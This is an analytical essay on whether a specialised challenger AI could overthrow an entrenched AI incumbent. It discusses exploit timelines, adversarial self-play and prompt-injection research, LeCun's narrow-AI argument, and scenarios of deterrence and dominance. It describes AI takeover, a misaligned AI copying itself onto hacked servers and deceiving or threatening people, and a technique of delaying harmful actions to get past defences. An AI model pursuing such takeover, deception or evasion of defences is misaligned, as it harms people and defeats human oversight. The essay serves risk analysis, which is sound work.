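Suppose an exploit starts at one of an incumbent's 1,000 sites and the number of affected sites doubles every hour. If the incumbent stops the spread after five hours, it loses 32 sites, or about 3%, but if it takes ten hours, it loses all 1,000.

Human defenders often start late. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates −7 days for 2025, which means attackers on average began using a flaw a week before its patch was released. These averages cover only exploited flaws, which are a small and unusual share of all flaws.

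Attacks can also continue after a patch is released. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch was available, and three more exploited it afterwards.

Intruders also have time to prepare before anyone notices them, a median of 14 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. A challenger could use that time to spread quietly and then strike every site at once. The outcome would then depend on how quickly the incumbent detected the preparations, because repairs begun after the strike would come too late.

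An AI incumbent might be much faster than these human defenders. The systems in DARPA's competition took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. But they first had to find the flaw, and a patch protects only the machines it is installed on.

### Attacking itself first

If the incumbent looked for its own flaws by attacking copies of itself, the copies might overlook the same flaws it does, as in self-play. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained some language models to hide security weaknesses in code and others to find them. They point out that models from the same family make correlated errors, so a model reviewing code is worst at catching the weaknesses that models from its own family tend to introduce.

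The researchers also report that when one attacker trains against one defender, the pair settles on a single strategy and both stop learning. The defender's score keeps rising anyway, because its opponent is no longer improving. An incumbent that relied on such a score could wrongly conclude that it was getting safer.

To avoid this, Pahwa and colleagues used four attackers and four defenders, regularly replaced the weakest, and measured progress against an outside attacker. When they applied the method to jailbreaks, it cut the attackers' success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%. An incumbent could do something similar, but it would need attackers that differed from itself, and building those might create rivals.

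### When both sides adapt

Recent experiments have let attackers and defenders respond to each other over many rounds. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) pitted a program that searches for prompt injections against a language model that trains on the successful attacks. They also ran the experiment with one side frozen.

| Which side adapted | Attack success rate at the start | Attack success rate at the end |
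|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 27% | 66% |
| Defender only | 40% | 0% |
| Both | 29% | 3% |

The defender came out ahead when both sides adapted, but the contest favoured it. Training changed the defender, while the attacker improved only its search and kept the same language model. The defender also survived every successful attack and could study it afterwards. A decisive exploit would leave the incumbent no chance to adapt.

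The finished defender still failed against 8% of attacks in one set of tests and 12% in another, both of which adapt to the defence they face. Yang and colleagues also rewrote 48 existing attacks so that the target continued its normal work for several steps before doing anything harmful. This delay raised the attacks' success rate against one existing defence from 8% to 54%.

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote programs to attack a simulated self-driving car and programs to defend it. Over eight generations, each side could read the other's previous programs before revising its own.

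In the second generation, all five attacks stopped the car from finishing in time. The defending agent noticed that several of them had the same downstream effect, so it wrote a recovery program that could control the car directly. In the third generation, the car reached its goal in all five matches.

The recovery program had a rule to stand down if it detected another program sending commands to the controls. In the fourth generation, one attacker sent such commands on purpose, so the recovery program stood down and the car crashed. A single defence had stopped five different attacks, but it also gave the attackers a new shared weakness.

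Over all eight generations, the car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches. A simulated humanoid robot did worse, reaching its goal in 11 of 90 trials against attacks that had worked on the undefended robot. Benaharon and colleagues conclude that the repairs fixed particular failures without making either system robust for long. But they ran only one series for each robot, and they gave the attackers access to the robots' internal messages, which a real challenger would first have to obtain.

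### One blow or a long contest

A challenger has the best chance if it wins before the incumbent learns anything. The incumbent might well consist of copies of one model running on similar software, so one flaw could affect all of them. If the challenger had perfected its exploit elsewhere and spread unnoticed, the incumbent's skill at repair would not matter, because no working part would be left to make repairs. A stored backup would still need a computer to run on, and it would have the same flaw.

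The incumbent, however, could recover if even one capable part survived, perhaps because that part was offline or ran different software. The surviving part could study the attack, repair the flaw and rebuild. If the challenger survived the failure of its first exploit, it would then need a new one against an opponent that was expecting another attack.

The example with five parts shows how much this learning helps. Suppose a challenger makes up to six attacks, and the incumbent recovers fully from any attack that leaves it a working part. If the incumbent learns nothing, each attack has an 11.6% chance of bringing down all five parts, and the chance that at least one of the six succeeds is 52%. If the incumbent finds and removes the shared flaw after the first attack, each later attack has only a 1.7% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 19%, more than half of which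 comes from the first attack.

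## Would an AI built only to defeat the incumbent have the advantage?

In February 2016 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, posted an idea there to reassure people who feared that an AI might take over the world. He wrote that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, people would only need to build a narrow AI whose sole purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with the same computing resources, the narrow AI would win because it could use them all for the fight, while the general AI would also have to use some to take over the world. He pointed out that machines could already beat people in narrow domains such as chess, where a $30 toy could win.

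LeCun put the post inside mock computer tags that marked it as not really serious. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, took the tags to refer to the narrow AI and answered only the rest of the post. But LeCun made the same argument without the tags in 2019, in a Facebook debate with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers. He said the second machine would win every time "because specialized machines always beat general ones".

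Later versions of LeCun's argument no longer depend on equal resources. In a June 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, he said that good people outnumber bad actors and have more funding, so they will have more powerful AI. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he described the contest as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI" and argued that breakthroughs spread too fast for anybody to get far ahead. He was still sceptical of AI companies' warnings in May 2026, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

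All these versions assume that the defenders have at least as much computing power as the rogue AI. A challenger to an entrenched incumbent would probably have much less, so specialisation would have to make up the difference.

### How much would specialisation have to help?

Suppose the challenger has a fraction c of the incumbent's computing power and spends all of it on attack, while the incumbent spends a share f of its own on defence. Suppose also that each unit of computing achieves s times as much in attack as in defence. The challenger then has the advantage if

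s > f / c

| Share of its computing power the incumbent spends on defence (f) | s needed with equal computing power | s needed with 5% of the incumbent's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 1 | 20 |

If the challenger and the incumbent have equal resources, LeCun's argument works unless defence is much easier than attack. Unless s is above 1, a challenger with 5% of the incumbent's resources has no advantage from the incumbent's divided effort once the incumbent spends more than 5% of its resources on defence.

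Nobody knows what s would be. The Go adversary shows that specialising can take little compute, but training KataGo to resist an attack that had already been found took even less.

The incumbent's effort may also be less divided than LeCun assumed. An entrenched AI has already taken over, so it no longer has to devote resources to doing so. Many of its other activities, such as building chip factories or doing AI research, would also strengthen its defences. It could move more computing power to defence as soon as it noticed a threat. The challenger couldn't devote everything to attack, because it would also have to stay hidden and keep itself supplied with electricity and hardware.

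The incumbent could specialise too. Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a single trained AI with the skills of a top AI researcher could run as hundreds of thousands of copies. An incumbent could assign some of those copies to work only on security, or have them train a narrow AI to hunt for challengers. If specialised machines always beat general ones, the incumbent should build a specialised defender, and it could build a larger one than the challenger could.

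### How narrow could the challenger be?

A toy chess computer can beat a person because both have to play chess. It couldn't stop the person from taking out its batteries. The rules of Go similarly protect Go programs by limiting opponents to legal moves.

An incumbent could respond to an attack in many ways, such as cutting the power to a data centre, paying people to find the attacker, or moving to other hardware. A challenger that could only break into computers could not counter most of these. The more responses it had to handle, the more general it would have to be, and the less it would resemble LeCun's narrow AI.

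Narrow software can still do physical damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged uranium enrichment in Iran, searched for particular industrial controllers and made the centrifuges they ran spin until they failed. It also sent false readings to the monitoring systems so the operators didn't see what was happening. But people had planned the attack in advance, and Iran kept enriching uranium afterwards.

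A narrow challenger might be enough if the incumbent depended completely on one thing that the challenger was built to attack. For example, if every copy of the incumbent ran on the same software, a challenger that was very good at exploiting that software might win before any other skill mattered. Otherwise, people or a more general AI would have to do what the challenger couldn't. This arrangement could suit a weak challenger if people were still free to help it.

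### Would there be a good AI to send?

LeCun assumes that people can build a powerful AI that does what they want. *Munk AI debate*, an essay on a 2023 public debate with LeCun, objects that good people can't use their good AIs to stop bad ones if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI good. This is a serious problem for the challenger, because a misaligned incumbent would exist only if its makers had failed to make it good or had not tried. The challenger's makers would have to succeed, probably with fewer resources and under the incumbent's control.

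A challenger with such a narrow purpose might be easier to build, since people would not have to teach it everything they value. But if its makers got that purpose slightly wrong, it could be hard to switch off, because it would be very good at destroying other AIs and resisting other AIs' attempts to stop it.

Bengio, one of LeCun's best-known critics, also wants to use specialised AIs as guards. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes building AIs that try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and using them to monitor AI agents and act as guardrails. These guards would have an easier job than a challenger, because people would still control the agents and could install the guards before anything went wrong.

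Even a majority of good AIs might lose to a few bad ones. Bengio argues that the result depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and that rogue AIs could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. Human attackers hesitate to use such weapons because the disease could spread back to them, but that risk would not deter an AI whose goal was to eliminate humanity.

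The same reasoning partly favours the challenger when it attacks, because it could choose the time and method, while the incumbent would have to be ready for every combination. But a pathogen harms people, not computers, so the attack that gives Bengio's rogue AI its advantage would be useless against the incumbent. The incumbent could also threaten to release a pathogen if anyone attacked.

### Exploits run in both directions

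An incumbent could search for flaws in the challenger without waiting to be attacked, and the capability-gap experiments with language models suggest that its search would probably be easier. A specialised challenger might also be especially fragile outside its specialty. The Go adversary, for example, lost to a novice.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that worked on the Go attack, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay mostly about strong systems exploiting weaker ones. Many plans for making an AI safe use a second "helper" AI to train or check it. For example, the helper might score the main AI's answers, and training would push the main AI towards high-scoring answers. If the helper has blind spots, this training rewards the main AI for finding them. The essay rates this risk as high for such plans. Such training might produce a misaligned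 incumbent, and the challenger might become misaligned the same way, since the people training it would probably also rely on helpers.

How well each side can attack depends on what it knows about the other. The FAR.AI essay distinguishes attackers who have only a general idea of how a system works, attackers who can query it, and attackers who have its weights and code. With more computing power, the incumbent could build a more detailed model of the challenger than the challenger could build of it, but only if it had enough information about the challenger. It could practise on an exact copy if the challenger's makers had published its weights, but if nobody outside the project knew the challenger existed, it could prepare only for challengers in general.

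Secrecy could make a large difference. Suppose the challenger needs ten months on average to find a working exploit, and the incumbent can find and eliminate a known challenger at four times that rate. If both searches are equally likely to succeed at any moment and both start today, the challenger finishes first with probability 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. If the incumbent learns of the challenger only after six months, the probability rises to

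1 − e^(−0.6) + e^(−0.6) × 0.2 ≈ 56%

The incumbent could also slow the search without knowing about any particular challenger. It could restrict who gets advanced chips, watch for unusual electricity use, and inspect large training runs. These measures would take away resources that LeCun assumes the challenger has.

### What an aligned challenger would refuse to do

A misaligned AI could copy itself onto hacked servers, spend stolen money, and deceive or threaten people into helping it. An AI that respected the law could do none of this. It might even need the owner's permission to remove the incumbent from a computer, or the authority of a police force, whose jurisdiction would end at a national border.

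Staying within the law has advantages too. A lawful defender could get money, staff and information openly, and governments and companies might cooperate with it. These advantages matter most before an AI takes over, because an entrenched incumbent might control those governments and companies and might have changed the law to forbid any attack on itself.

The challenger's makers could let it break the incumbent's laws but still want it to protect people. That would rule out some of the most effective attacks. If the incumbent ran the power grid and the hospitals, erasing all its computers could kill many people. The incumbent might put its most important systems in such places for that reason. Suppose a challenger has ten possible attacks, each with an independent 10% chance of success. If it can try all ten, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If it has to rule out six as too harmful,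 the chance falls to 34%.

### Would a superintelligent AI still have exploitable flaws?

LeCun's narrow AI needs a flaw in the incumbent to exploit. The FAR.AI essay considers whether AI systems will ever stop being exploitable, and its bar is fairly low, since a system passes if nobody can practically exploit it to cause a catastrophe. Attackers could still trick it into giving them 10% more in every trade, or even divert most of its resources for a while, as long as the damage was not permanent and they eventually ran out of tricks. An incumbent could therefore pass this test and still have many flaws that are not decisive.

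The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers reach this standard before AI transforms the world, 45% that they reach it afterwards, and 35% that they never do. These are subjective estimates from 2023 about AI in general, not about an incumbent trying to protect itself.

The main reason for optimism is that far more money and effort, including that of AI researchers, would go into robustness once much of the economy depended on AI. The essay compares robustness with cryptography. People broke one another's codes for centuries, and as late as the Second World War each side read many of the other's messages. But the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 2001, had withstood more than two decades of study when the essay appeared. Robustness might likewise be hard to achieve but lasting. If so, a challenger would have to attack before the incumbent became robust.

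The case for "never" is that progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders. Intelligence hasn't made people immune to manipulation, even though they evolved among others who had reasons to deceive them. Some cult members have given up their possessions, their freedom and even their lives. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is possible, but according to the essay, exploits will probably be much harder to limit in open-ended situations.

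If powerful AIs do remain exploitable, the essay sees several possible outcomes:

- **Constant conflict.** AIs keep exploiting one another. This could be very destructive, or it could mostly move wealth from one AI to another.
- **Deterrence.** AIs hold back because they expect retaliation. This is less stable than nuclear deterrence, because there are more possible attackers and it is often hard to tell who was responsible for a computer attack.
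- **Agreement.** AIs promise not to attack, perhaps by changing themselves so that they provably can't. Others might find it hard to check that they had really done so.
- **Dominance.** One AI gets far enough ahead to defend itself against all the weaker ones.

An incumbent that has already won is closest to the last outcome, in which the dominant AI stays in control despite its remaining flaws. A challenger with a good exploit might try to move towards deterrence by threatening to use it unless the incumbent made concessions. The threat would be weak because proving that the exploit exists would help the incumbent find and repair the flaw. A country, by contrast, can show that it has nuclear missiles without making them useless. An agreement would be hard to get for a similar reason. As Bengio notes, negotiation works only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other.

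### What "stronger" means

Part of this disagreement is about what "stronger" means. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence is a collection of many skills, so it makes no sense to say that one being is simply more intelligent than another. Orangutans, for example, are better than people at many of the skills needed to survive in a forest. On this view, a narrow AI that destroys a general one was stronger at fighting, and its win is no more surprising than a chess program beating a biologist at chess.

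Bengio uses "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses human experts at practically every cognitive task, which would include finding flaws and defending against attacks. This definition compares the system only with people, so a narrow AI could still be better than a superintelligence at one kind of attack. If "stronger" means better than the challenger at every skill the contest requires, the challenger can't have the advantage LeCun describes. To win, it would need luck, surprise or a flaw that the incumbent had failed to remove despite its greater skill.

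The other disagreements are empirical. They include how much computing power a challenger could get, how much specialisation helps against an opponent that fights back, and how many different skills it takes to remove an entrenched AI. Another is whether robustness keeps up with capability, which the FAR.AI essay proposes to study by measuring how quickly each improves as systems grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the strongest systems will become easier to exploit relative to their abilities, which will help a specialised challenger. If it improves faster, the gap between robustness and capability will close. Later experiments on language models of different sizes gave mixed results.
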